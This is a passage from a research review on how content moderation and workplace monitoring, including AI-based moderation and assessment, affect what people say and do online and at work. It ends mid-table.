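People may also stay silent online for reasons unrelated to moderation, such as fear of their followers. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 social media users and found that those who had larger audiences and felt less supported were less likely to share their opinions. Those who did speak often moved their views towards what they thought the group believed.

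### Altered captions in 200,000 film recaps

Interviews can't show whether people disguise the words that platforms actually restrict. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) studied this question in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had far more followers. The creators narrate the plot and show the same words as captions. In an altered caption, Latin letters replace some of the Chinese characters, but the narrator still says the original word aloud.

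Zhao used an AI model to find these alterations and checked its suggestions by hand, producing a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the channels altered words at least once, and 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Creators altered words about killing the most, but only in 5.5% of uses, which suggests that not all of them believed a plain "kill" would get a video suppressed.

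Zhao checked whether the altered words were risky by using Cizhua and Check51, two commercial programs that creators use to check their text before posting. He restored a sample of captions to their original wording and ran them through both programs. Of the 171 altered words in the sample, at least one program flagged 61, or 36%. Together, the programs raised about 4,000 flags, most of them for words that creators had not altered.

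This is a poor match in both directions, but it doesn't show that creators were wrong about Douyin. The programs are commercial products whose makers also have to guess the platform's rules, and flagging too much makes the programs look more useful. Zhao treats their warnings as a rough guide to what creators believe. If so, the 36% compares creators' guesses with those of the software makers, without checking either against Douyin's rules.

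Douyin's own statements are better evidence about the rules. The company has repeatedly said that it allows many of the words people alter. Liang Li, one of its vice presidents, said it was a rumour that users must write *mi* instead of "money", and that the restrictions applied only to people selling things. Douyin also says that it can recognise banned words in disguise. If both claims are true, altering words is pointless, because people can already use the allowed words and Douyin will catch the banned ones anyway. Douyin has an interest in people believing this, but many creators evidently don't.

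Some of the caution began with Chinese advertising law, which prohibits absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first". The authorities have fined many online merchants under it. Zhao found more than 10,000 altered uses of such words, nearly all in captions that described films and advertised nothing. Creators seem to have heard about the fines and applied the rule far outside its scope. They altered 3.0% of absolute words in the 498 videos with built-in advertisements, compared with 2.2% in others they posted on the same day, which suggests that some of them knew where the rule applied. But they altered words about police and drugs less than half as often in the videos with advertisements, which Zhao can't explain.

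He argues that beliefs about moderation drive algospeak more than moderation itself does. That is plausible, though he measured neither directly. The best support may be that he found the captions on YouTube, even though their creators probably disguised the words because of what they believed about Douyin's software.

Hardly any of the altered words were about Xi Jinping or LGBTQ subjects. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these topics altogether because the penalties are too severe to risk even a disguised word. Such avoidance could not have shown up in the TikTok interviews. Another possible explanation, at least for Xi, is that few film plots give creators a reason to mention him.

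### Does TikTok hide one side's political videos?

A creator notices when a platform deletes her video, but a shadow-banned video looks just like one that nobody wanted to watch. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) describes a representative American survey on how people had worked out that they were shadow banned. The most common answer, at 44%, was a drop in likes, views or other engagement, and 42% had looked for their posts from a second account. Checking from a second account is the better method, but it can only reveal posts that have disappeared, not posts that the platform shows to fewer people.

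Shadow bans do exist, and platforms openly say they reduce the reach of posts that come close to breaking their rules. But Ibrahim and Girmay cite repeated tests of about 25,000 American Twitter accounts that found shadow bans to be rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots.

The researchers wanted to know whether TikTok shows one political side's videos to fewer people. They tracked 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and American immigration enforcement. From 3 to 28 April 2026 they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, collecting 556,946 observations. They measured reach as views per thousand followers.

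When the researchers pooled all the hourly counts, as earlier research had pooled posts, pro-Israel videos appeared to reach more people than pro-Palestinian ones. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, meaning chance alone would essentially never produce such a gap. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead, using a single typical value for each.

| Israel and Palestine: what counts as one observation | Chance that the pro-Israel one ranks higher | p-value |
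|---|---|---|
| An account (25 in total) | 53% | 0.81 |
| A video | 62% | 0.0004 |
| A video in a given hour | At most 62% | About 10⁻¹⁴⁶ |

The hourly figure is misleading because it treats every count as separate evidence, even though a video's view count at one o'clock is almost the same as it was at noon. Ibrahim and Girmay calculate that their 173,050 hourly counts on the three subjects held about as much information as 960 independent videos, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts.

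They also tested both comparisons on data with no real effect, by shuffling the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times. The hourly comparison still found a significant difference between the sides in 95% of the shuffles. The comparison of accounts found one in 4%, about the rate expected by chance.

The sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and views don't rise in proportion to followers. In the Trump group, an account with ten times the followers got only about 5.4 times the views, so its views per follower were 46% lower even without suppression. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, and the researchers began tracking those accounts' videos much sooner after posting.

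The audit found no evidence that TikTok suppressed either side. A randomly chosen pro-Trump account had a 54% chance of outranking an anti-Trump one, but the margin of error runs from 33% to about 75%. Ibrahim and Girmay say this rules out moderate-to-large effects, which is too strong a claim. If pro-Trump accounts came out ahead 70% of the time, a study of 31 accounts could easily have missed it.

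TikTok could also demote single posts. If it demoted two of an account's twelve videos, the account's median would hardly change. To check for this, Ibrahim and Girmay compared individual videos, adjusting for followers, age and the similarity of videos from the same account. They estimated that pro-Trump videos got more than twice as many views, but the estimate was so uncertain that the difference could be due to chance. This uncertainty is the main reason to want a larger study.

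Videos from the anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian sides got more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay think the creators may be mistaking a devoted audience for suppression. But a video would also get few views and many likes per view if TikTok showed it mainly to the creator's fans.

The audit can't show whether the creators in the interviews were right. They complained mostly about how TikTok treated videos on sex education, race and gay life, whereas Ibrahim and Girmay compared two sides of the same political argument. If TikTok reduced the reach of both sides equally, their method would not detect it.

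### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

On Facebook, researchers could see what the software did as well as how people reacted. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. Cheng worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. Software gave each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to break the rules against violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, so that others saw them only if they changed their settings. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and sent a warning to the people who posted them.

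A comment that scores just above a threshold is practically the same as one that scores just below, but the software treats them differently. The researchers therefore compared what happened after the two kinds of comment. This approximates a randomised experiment, though only for comments near the thresholds. The table shows the effects on people who had not recently broken the rules.

| Period afterwards | Later violations, after deletion with a warning | Posts and comments, after deletion with a warning | Later violations, after hiding | Posts and comments, after hiding |
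|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −0.12 | −4.6 | +0.01 | −0.6 |
| 28 days | −0.19 | −2.0 | +0.03 | −0.4 |

People just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 hidden or deleted comments in the following week, and deletion with a warning cut that number by about half. None of the effects of hiding differed reliably from zero. The hiding sample was large enough that a first-week effect a quarter the size of deletion's would probably have shown up.

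The obvious explanation is that the warning changed what people believed, while those whose comments Facebook hid didn't know it had happened. But Facebook hides milder comments than it deletes, and people who write milder comments may react differently. Deletion also removes the comment for everyone, which can stop a quarrel whether or not the author gets a warning.

Some of the effect clearly didn't depend on people believing they were being watched. In threads with up to 20 comments, deleting one comment led to about 0.9 fewer violations by other people, even though Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything. They presumably behaved better because they never saw the provocation. This can't so easily explain why the warned authors were still breaking fewer rules four weeks later, wherever they commented.

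Violations here means comments that Facebook's systems hid or deleted. An author who had learned to write "unalive" would seem to have reformed.

### Two trials on Nextdoor

Nextdoor is a social network for neighbours, who join with their real names and addresses. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials there, each with 100,000 users. In each trial, half of the users saw Nextdoor with a filter for offensive content and half saw it without.

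In the first trial, in 2022, the filter worked only after someone had reported a comment, by which time many people had read it. It reduced views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The filter did not measurably change how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive things they wrote in either trial. The only other difference was that the comments people read in the second trial were very slightly less toxic.

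Grüning and Katsaros link these results to the Facebook study and argue that filtering fails to change behaviour because nobody tells authors that their posts are hidden. They may well be right, but their trials are weak evidence for it, because they randomised the potential readers of offensive posts rather than the authors. If a man insulted his neighbour, Nextdoor hid the insult from everyone in the filtered group, whichever group he was in himself. Authors in both groups were equally filtered and equally unaware of it, so comparing the groups does not measure how filtering affects authors.

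Offensive writing was also very rare. In the second trial, each group of 50,000 people wrote only about 100 offensive comments in the 60 days after the trial began, so even a sizeable change might have gone unnoticed. The trials do show that people who see less abuse don't visit more, talk more or become nicer, at least within a couple of months.

A randomised trial would be fairly simple to design. The platform would hide borderline comments as usual but tell only a random half of the people who wrote them. Because the software would treat all the comments alike, any difference in what the two groups wrote next would come from the notice.

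### Notices about moderation and notices about tracking

A general announcement that a site moderates its content may affect people much less than Facebook's warnings about something they had already written. In an experiment published in 2023, Stoycheff, who also ran the 2015 survey about airstrikes, showed people a website's privacy policy that mentioned either content moderation or cookies, the small files that sites use to track visitors. Both caused negative feelings, but only the mention of cookies made people less willing to express themselves politically.

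*Browser cookies make people more cautious online, study finds*, her own account in The Conversation, describes the people who saw the cookie notice as angry and afraid. They also reported less desire to voice opinions, search for information or go against the status quo. The study recorded what people said they wanted to do and did not count what they posted.

The rule for speaking or staying silent suggests why moderation might worry people less than tracking does. A moderator normally does nothing worse to an ordinary visitor than delete her comment, so *s*, the harm from a flag, is small. But she doesn't know who will see her tracking data or what they might do with it. A TikTok creator who earns her living from her videos has much more to lose from moderation, so Stoycheff's result may not apply to her.

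Telling people that national security required the cookies or the moderation reduced some of their fear but didn't make them more willing to speak. If fear of punishment were the only reason for their reluctance, reducing it should have made them more willing. The result fits Penney's view that people don't simply calculate their risks, though the drop in fear may have been too small to have a measurable effect.

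From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) exposed large platforms to fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to delete illegal content. An early study, the Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG*, found that the law had not led to mass requests for takedowns. Critics had predicted mass deletion.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, estimated that the law reduced the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees by 4%. They used difference in differences, which compares changes in a group that a law should affect more with changes in a group that it should affect less. In a later version, Jiménez Durán and colleagues report that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to the law's effects.

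These effects are small and don't isolate the role of belief, because the law changed both what platforms did and what users expected to happen to them. A far-right user might tone down his tweets for either reason. The later version also found that people used the moderated platforms more. If fear of deletion drove some people away, increased use by others more than offset the loss, perhaps because they found the platforms less unpleasant.

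### Bots and human moderators on Reddit

People might react differently to software than to a human moderator. On Reddit, volunteers run thousands of communities and often use bots to remove posts. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million removal explanations addressed to individual users from 2021 to 2025. They sorted the senders into bots, individual moderators and shared accounts with "modteam" in the name. They then scored each user from 0 to 1 on self-censorship (an unusually steep fall in posting) and on compliance (neither withdrawing nor continuing to have posts removed).

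Users censored themselves least and complied most after hearing from a bot. Their average self-censorship score was 0.07 lower than that of users who heard from an individual moderator, and 0.09 lower than that of users who heard from a shared account. These gaps are large, given that the average score was 0.08 after formatting mistakes and 0.15 after harmful or illegal posts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users see a bot as applying a rule without judging anyone, and a shared account as an institution that nobody can argue with.

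Bots and people deal with different problems, though. More than half of the bots' messages were about matters like an account being too new, compared with about 15% of those from individual moderators. Someone whose account is too new only has to wait. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern within every type of violation, with the widest gap for the most serious ones. That makes the difference in problems a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because even among harmful posts, bots may handle the clear cases while people handle the bitter disputes.

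The researchers identified bots by usernames that contained "bot" or "auto". Many of these bots probably apply simple rules, such as a minimum account age, without analysing what a post means. So the study is better evidence about automatic enforcement than about AI. As on Facebook, a user who evades the rules by altering a word counts as compliant.

### Rule-following and lost speech

The Facebook results allow a rough estimate of how much less people post and comment for each violation that visible moderation prevents. In the first week, a deletion with a warning prevented 0.12 violations and reduced the author's posts and comments by 4.6, or about 39 for each violation prevented. In the short threads, deleting a comment led to about 14 fewer comments from all users combined for each violation prevented.

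Not all of the missing comments are a loss, since some would have continued a quarrel that the author may have been glad to leave. Still, 39 to 1 is a lot of ordinary talk, and Facebook was acting on borderline cases. Facebook accepts in its policy that people often threaten violence without meaning it, so some of the authors it warned had probably only been joking.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the fall in commenting was temporary while the fall in violations lasted. The lasting fall in violations is well supported, but the recovery in commenting is less certain, because the 28-day estimate for posts and comments is a fall of 2.0, with a margin of error from a fall of 10 to a rise of 6. People may have returned to their old habits, or they may have kept commenting less by an amount too small for the study to detect.

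Deletion also silences people directly. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) found that very few of the deleted comments it examined on Facebook and YouTube were illegal. According to Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*, where the researchers summarise their findings, these deletions have a chilling effect. But people were willing to post the comments that were deleted, so to find a chilling effect the researchers would have to look for comments that people never wrote. Platforms may also have good reasons to delete some lawful comments, such as spam or personal abuse.

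Secret filtering seems to avoid chilling speech, since people who don't know about it carry on as before, and the Facebook figures support this for individual authors. But once people learn that platforms do this, anyone whose post does badly can suspect a shadow ban. The people in the American survey who blamed a shadow ban for a fall in engagement had no good way to check.

Notices could help with that. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to tell authors when they remove or demote a post, as Grüning and Katsaros point out. If a platform did this every time, a creator who got no notice would know that her video had failed to interest people. But she would have to trust the platform to send a notice every time. Douyin told its users that many of the words they disguised were allowed, but they kept disguising them, much as the promise of encryption failed to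 reassure people in Kazakhstan.

The wording of a notice also matters. On Reddit, longer messages were associated with more repeat violations after serious offences, while explanations that gave reasons were associated with fewer repeat violations after formatting mistakes, where the user could see what to fix.

Appeals can reduce the harm from a false alarm. The student who put the false alarm rate at 6% stayed silent because she expected to lose 12 by sending a message worth 10 to her. If she believed that an appeal would fully reverse half of all false alarms, her expected loss would fall to 6 and she would send the message. As long as appeals fail for people who broke the rules, someone who means to break them gains nothing, so in principle a good appeals process reduces the chilling effect without weakening deterrence.

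Even a successful appeal may recover only part of the loss, because a video about this morning's news is worth little if the platform restores it three days later. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2020 that users who could contest an automated decision still tended to see the system as unfair.

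## Workers monitored by software and by managers

One American company let researchers change how closely its staff thought it was watching them. The company employed callers to ask for donations by telephone and paid them according to how many pledges they obtained, which gave them a reason to record a pledge from someone who had said no. To catch false pledges, the company called back some of the people who had supposedly agreed to give.

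Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor published the experiment in 2002. At some call centres, the company told staff about fewer of the false pledges it found, so they had reason to think it was checking less. It was actually calling back more donors than before, which gave the researchers a separate and more accurate count of the cheating.

Suppose a caller falsely reports ten pledges in a month (the figures are made up). If the company calls back four of the supposed donors and confronts her about all four, she will estimate that it catches about 40% of her false pledges. If it calls back six but mentions only one, her estimate will be closer to 10%, although the true rate has risen to 60%.

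A sizeable group of callers invented more pledges when the checks seemed laxer. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites this result as consistent with a model of "rational cheaters", who cheat when they expect to gain more than they lose. But another large group did not respond to the change. Those who responded most tended to think that the company treated its staff unfairly and did not care about them. Resentment may make cheating easier to justify, or people who cheat may find it convenient to think badly of their employer.

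The company presumably did not punish callers for false pledges it never mentioned. A caller who thought the checks had become laxer was therefore right that her risk of punishment had fallen, although she was wrong about what the company knew. Monitoring a caller who would never invent a pledge deters nothing and can only lose the employer money and goodwill.

### Theft, crashes and unwashed hands

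Employers still have good reasons to monitor workers. Pay schemes that make people work harder can also make them cheat. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes an experiment in which more than 80 workers made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying them by their rank among colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage. Callers who invent pledges also hurt honest colleagues, whose results look poor by comparison. An employer who wants the extra productivity needs some way to limit the cheating and sabotage.

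Employers also use software to monitor workers for theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that had installed software to find signs of theft in their sales records, such as a waiter charging several tables for the same drink and pocketing the difference. They reported in 2015 that, after the software was installed, the theft it could identify fell by about 22%, or roughly $25 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by about 7%, or roughly $3,000 a week.

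The rise in revenue was more than a hundred times the fall in identified theft. Some of the rise may have come from a drop in thefts that the software could not detect, but the researchers thought that staff who could no longer steal put more effort into serving and selling. The restaurants did not get the software at random, so other improvements may have contributed. Still, this is some of the best evidence that monitoring can change real work as well as the activity it measures.

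Monitoring can make truck drivers safer. Hickman and Hanowski (2011) studied two American trucking companies whose trucks carried cameras that saved a clip when a driver braked or swerved sharply. For the first four weeks, the cameras recorded but nobody gave the drivers feedback. Managers then began reviewing the clips with them, and over the next 13 weeks risky incidents per mile fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The study only compared the periods before and after feedback began, so weather or traffic may explain part of the fall. But drivers can hardly avoid triggering the camera except by driving more smoothly, which is what the employer wants.

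Staats, Dai, Hofmann and Milkman (2017) followed 71 hospital units that used electronic badges to record whether each worker cleaned their hands when required. Compliance rose sharply at first, then gradually declined over three and a half years. Some units later stopped the monitoring, and compliance there fell below its original level, so an employer who starts this kind of monitoring may have to continue it. Perhaps people who used to wash their hands out of conviction had come to do it because they were being monitored.

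*The Invisible Eye* found that call-centre employees handled calls better when their electronic assessments were closer together. This is a correlation, and supervisors may choose whom to assess. The true benefit could be larger than the study suggests if supervisors mostly assess struggling employees, or smaller if well-run teams assess more often.

### Little effect on average performance

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), Ravid, White and colleagues combined 94 samples from workplaces and laboratories, with 23,461 people in total. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. Monitoring raised stress whatever form it took, although workers had better attitudes where it was more open and less invasive. In a 2020 version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*,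 they reported that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached much the same conclusion from 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They had instead predicted that monitoring would improve performance, and an earlier meta-analysis had found that it did. The table gives their correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

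| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting resources | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If half of a workforce is monitored and stress follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means the typical monitored worker is more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored workers. Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies understate the effects in real jobs. This is plausible, since participants in one such study only put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. They also found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen the effects on satisfaction and stress.

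The last row of the table shows a positive correlation between monitoring and behavior such as loafing and waste, which monitoring should reduce. Workers may be retaliating against a sign of distrust. But employers with a theft problem are also more likely to install cameras, and that alone would produce the correlation.

An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. The software in the restaurants looked for specific kinds of theft, and the cameras in the lorries detected driving that was itself dangerous. By contrast, much office monitoring counts keystrokes or minutes online, which a worker can increase without getting more done. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that the bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look busy.

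### An AI supervisor that did not exist

Most of the studies in these meta-analyses compare monitoring with no monitoring. Four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) instead compare monitoring by an algorithm with monitoring by a person.

In the first study, 107 Americans wrote about a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had done so. They then rated how controlled they had felt and how much they had wanted to resist, for example by criticising the monitoring or trying to game it.

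The second and third studies took place on Zoom, mostly with students. Small groups thought of themes for a theme park, believing that either an AI or a research assistant was monitoring their work. After exactly three minutes, every group received a message that it was not coming up with enough ideas. Each participant then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park. Schlund and Zitek counted these ideas and noted who criticised the monitoring when asked for feedback on the study.

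The "AI Technology Feed" that appeared in the meeting was an ordinary Zoom account with no algorithm behind it, and the message went out at three minutes whatever the group had written. One student, unaware of this, complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate". The set-up closely resembles the bogus pipeline, except that the AI supposedly judged effort rather than read minds.

| Measure | Algorithm | Person | Difference in standard deviations |
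|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, from memory (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.32 | −0.32 |
| Wish to resist, from memory (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.54 | 2.93 | 0.31 |
| Ideas, first Zoom experiment (157 people) | 6.07 | 8.37 | −0.52 |
| Criticised monitoring, first Zoom experiment | 31% | 7% | |
| Autonomy, second Zoom experiment (117 people) | 3.91 | 4.61 | −0.70 |
| Ideas, second Zoom experiment | 6.18 | 7.74 | −0.43 |
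| Criticised monitoring, second Zoom experiment | 12% | 0% | |

In the first Zoom experiment, the research assistant joined the meeting and delivered the message aloud, while the supposed AI sent it in writing. People who heard from the assistant may have worked harder just because they had met someone. In the second experiment, all the groups received a written message from an account that showed only a name, so they differed only in whether people believed a human or an AI was behind it. Those who thought it was an AI still came up with about 20% fewer ideas.

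Schlund and Zitek had expected people to hold back ideas to reassert their freedom, but their data don't support this. People's sense of autonomy did not predict how many ideas they had, although a lower sense of autonomy was associated with more criticism. The supposed AI may have distracted people or made them uneasy. Every group was monitored, so the experiments cannot show whether human monitoring helped or AI monitoring did harm.

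The reaction could also depend on the task or the reward. The Zoom participants earned course credit or a small payment regardless of how many ideas they had. In Almog and colleagues' experiment, where good work earned a bonus, people who knew an AI would grade them wrote more than those who expected a human grader. Schlund and Zitek designed their studies before most people had used ChatGPT, so beliefs about what AI can understand may have changed a lot since then.

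Distrust of algorithmic management seems fairly general. In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) combined 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions about staff and applicants were associated with lower trust and lower perceived fairness. How strongly people reacted depended on how much the algorithm decided.

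### Help instead of judgement

Schlund and Zitek think people dislike algorithmic monitoring because they expect it to miss context. They quote a student who took exams under monitoring software: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." She feared that the software would mistake an innocent movement for cheating. People tend to overestimate how well others can read their intentions, so they worry less that a human watcher will misjudge them.

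If that is right, people should mind less when a mistake has no consequences. In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. They read that either an algorithm or a person did the analysis, and that its purpose was either to evaluate them or to help them develop.

When the monitoring was for evaluation, people felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person, by 0.30 standard deviations. They also reported a higher intention to quit (5.20 versus 4.92 on a scale from 1 to 7), but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the monitoring was for development, both differences were in the opposite direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

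In the rule for speaking or staying silent, using monitoring to help workers develop reduces *s*, the harm from a flag. Schlund and Zitek give the example of a smartwatch that fails to count a bicycle ride as exercise. Someone who uses the watch for her own benefit can ignore the error. If her insurer uses the count to set her premium, she can't ignore it and may decide to walk instead. A helpful purpose improves human feedback less, because a colleague who is only trying to help has still seen the worker's mistakes.

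In the imagined sales job, changing the purpose of the algorithm's monitoring lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points, about three times the difference between algorithmic and human monitoring when the purpose was evaluation. An employer choosing between software and supervisors might do better to consider how the results will be used.

However, a company can easily say that its monitoring is for development, and real employees will find out whether that is true. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if a company presents monitoring as help and then uses it to judge people. A single dismissal based on a "coaching" score would probably change what the whole office believed about the monitoring. Companies can't plausibly present some monitoring, such as facial recognition to catch misconduct, as help.

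### Hidden shortcuts in a phone factory

People who feel watched at work can also hide what they do well. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China with 14,000 workers. Its managers believed in visibility and could see across floors the length of several football fields. Hats of different colours showed everyone's rank, and whiteboards displayed each line's hourly output.

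Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers knew who they were. Over eleven working days, the students gathered about 800 hours of observations, which they dictated to him during breaks.

The students' new colleagues soon showed them "a ton of little tricks" for working faster, but warned them not to use the tricks when a manager came by. One job was to fit small metal covers onto circuit boards and label them with bar code stickers. Officially, workers had to fit and label the covers one at a time, then take the boards out again to scan them. Workers preferred to scan the stickers while they were still on the roll and put them on the covers in advance. The student who did this job thought this was at least four times as fast. Her trainer went back to the official procedure whenever a supervisor was close by.

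Lines therefore slowed down under observation. Bernstein calls this a reverse Hawthorne effect, after the idea that people work better when researchers are studying them. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they were not hiding extra output to protect their pay. They told the students that managers did not understand the work, and that explaining a better method was more trouble than concealing it. One described the result: "Everyone is happy: management sees what they want to see".

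Workers often showed managers a false picture of their work, and they left the suggestion boxes empty. On one line, the man in charge of the whiteboard always wrote that the line had made 240 units in the past hour, without looking at the computer. Lines that used more workers than the rules allowed sent the extra ones to a rest area before important visits.

In a second study, Bernstein had curtains hung around a few lines. Workers behind them could still see one another, and the factory still counted their output, but managers could no longer watch from across the floor. Output rose by about 10 to 15% and stayed higher for the rest of the five-month experiment. The size of the gain is uncertain because so few lines had curtains, and workers may have produced more because they enjoyed the special treatment. But the result fits what the students had seen.

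Managers could reasonably object that they can't tell good shortcuts from bad ones unless they know about them. Some workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and one tried to teach a student to inspect two phones at once. The workers said their methods caused no problems with quality or safety, but they had little way of knowing whether a phone failed six months later.

The factory workers could also see a manager's hat from a long way off, which gave them time to change their behaviour. A camera that analyses every movement would leave them no time unobserved. Workers might give up the faster method altogether, or they might learn which movements the software counts.

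### Polite words and short appointments

In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, an AI chatbot that runs in employees' headsets. According to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), it tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you" and alerts employees when a soda fountain is running low.

The warning about the soda fountain helps staff, but the record of polite words is closer to evaluation, and it measures only part of what a customer would call friendly. It would count a cashier who mutters "thank you" without looking up, and could miss one who chats warmly with a regular but doesn't use the expected words. If staff believe that only the words count, they may say them more often without customers feeling any better about the service. The company could test this by introducing Patty in randomly chosen restaurants first and comparing what customers say about the service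 there and in the other restaurants.

*As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic who adjusted medicines for people with diabetes, heart disease and other chronic conditions. Many of her patients spoke little English and needed an interpreter. Her employer tracked the number and length of her appointments, and managers told her to spend less time with patients.

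Suppose a pharmacist has seven hours for appointments and cuts them from 30 minutes to 20. The percentages in the table are made up.

| Length of appointment | Patients seen | Share who understand their medicines | Patients who understand their medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 14 | 90% | 12.6 |
| 20 minutes | 21 | 55% | 11.6 |

The employer's figures show a 50% rise in productivity, while the number of patients who go home knowing what to take falls by about 8%. If 80% of patients still understood after 20 minutes, the shorter appointments would be an improvement. The tracking system times appointments well, but it records the same thing in both cases, so more accurate timing would not help anyone decide whether the shorter appointments are better.

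Duong's managers told her what they had measured, but many workers have to guess. *Bossware Comes to California*, a report discussed in Lansing's *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (2026), names dozens of products that collect data on individual workers, often without their knowledge. Some track people outside working hours. While Lansing was reading the report, a friend working remotely at the same table muttered, "I think my boss is watching me." Unlike workers who have to guess, she could see her boss following along as she moved between spreadsheets.

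Secret monitoring can help employers catch theft, but it can't deter workers who don't know about it. California recently passed four laws that set some initial limits on automation at work. Requiring employers to disclose what they monitor could make workers bolder or more careful, depending on how much monitoring they had assumed.

### Messages to colleagues and union organising

Employers can also analyse what workers write. In February 2024 CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and other large companies were using software from Aware to analyse messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The software could show how groups of employees felt about a new policy and look for bullying or harassment. Aware said this analysis did not identify individuals, though a separate tool could do so in investigations.

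A company has a legitimate interest in finding harassment, and in learning that a policy is unpopular before people resign over it. But it will learn less if employees know about the software and distrust it. Suppose 30% of employees dislike a new policy, and half of them write something neutral because they think a manager might see it. Software that classifies every message correctly will report that 15% are unhappy, and the company may think the policy has been well received.

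There is little direct evidence on how much workplace monitoring changes what people tell their colleagues. Suggestion boxes sat empty in the factory Bernstein studied, which suggests that workers who hide things from managers also withhold useful criticism. The workers, however, blamed the effort of explaining more than fear of punishment. Bussewitz also mentions a college whose administrators read an adjunct professor's comments on students' personal essays. A teacher on a short contract might well write blander comments after that, but confirming it would require comparing comments from before and after.

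A chilling effect on union organising is even harder to measure, because organisers who distrust the company's messaging system can move to their own phones, much as some Google users moved to DuckDuckGo. Colleagues whom nobody thinks to invite are then left out. UAW members reported withdrawing from union activities, but they feared the government rather than their employer. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a group that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that companies can now build "dossiers" on staff to punish them or try to predict their behaviour. She also said that companies tend to test the more intrusive methods on workers with the least power, who risk the most by finding out whether their fears are justified.

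American labour law gives more weight to the fear of being watched than the Supreme Court did in *Clapper*. An employer can break the law by giving workers the impression that it is watching their union activities, even if it is not. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, considers whether a worker would reasonably assume from what the employer said or did that those activities were being watched. In October 2022 the board's general counsel urged it to presume that an employer was breaking the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from organising. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

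## Job applicants and paid writers judged by AI

A job applicant has to guess what her judge will reward. If she thinks the judge is an AI, she may present herself differently than she would to a person, even if no AI is involved.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, surveyed 1,421 applicants who had just played the assessment games of Equalture, a hiring company. The company had not told them who or what judged the games, but on average they leaned towards thinking it was an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected this, the more they said they had adapted their behaviour, though the correlation was weak (0.12). According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, the company's software doesn't use AI. Applicants who suspected an algorithm may still have been right, because the survey asked about an algorithm, which could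 be a simple scoring program.

### Analytical answers for an AI

Goergen and colleagues ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Typically, they told some people that an AI or algorithm would assess them and others that a person would. People who expected to be assessed by AI described themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and feelings.

| Situation | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor |
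|---|---|---|---|
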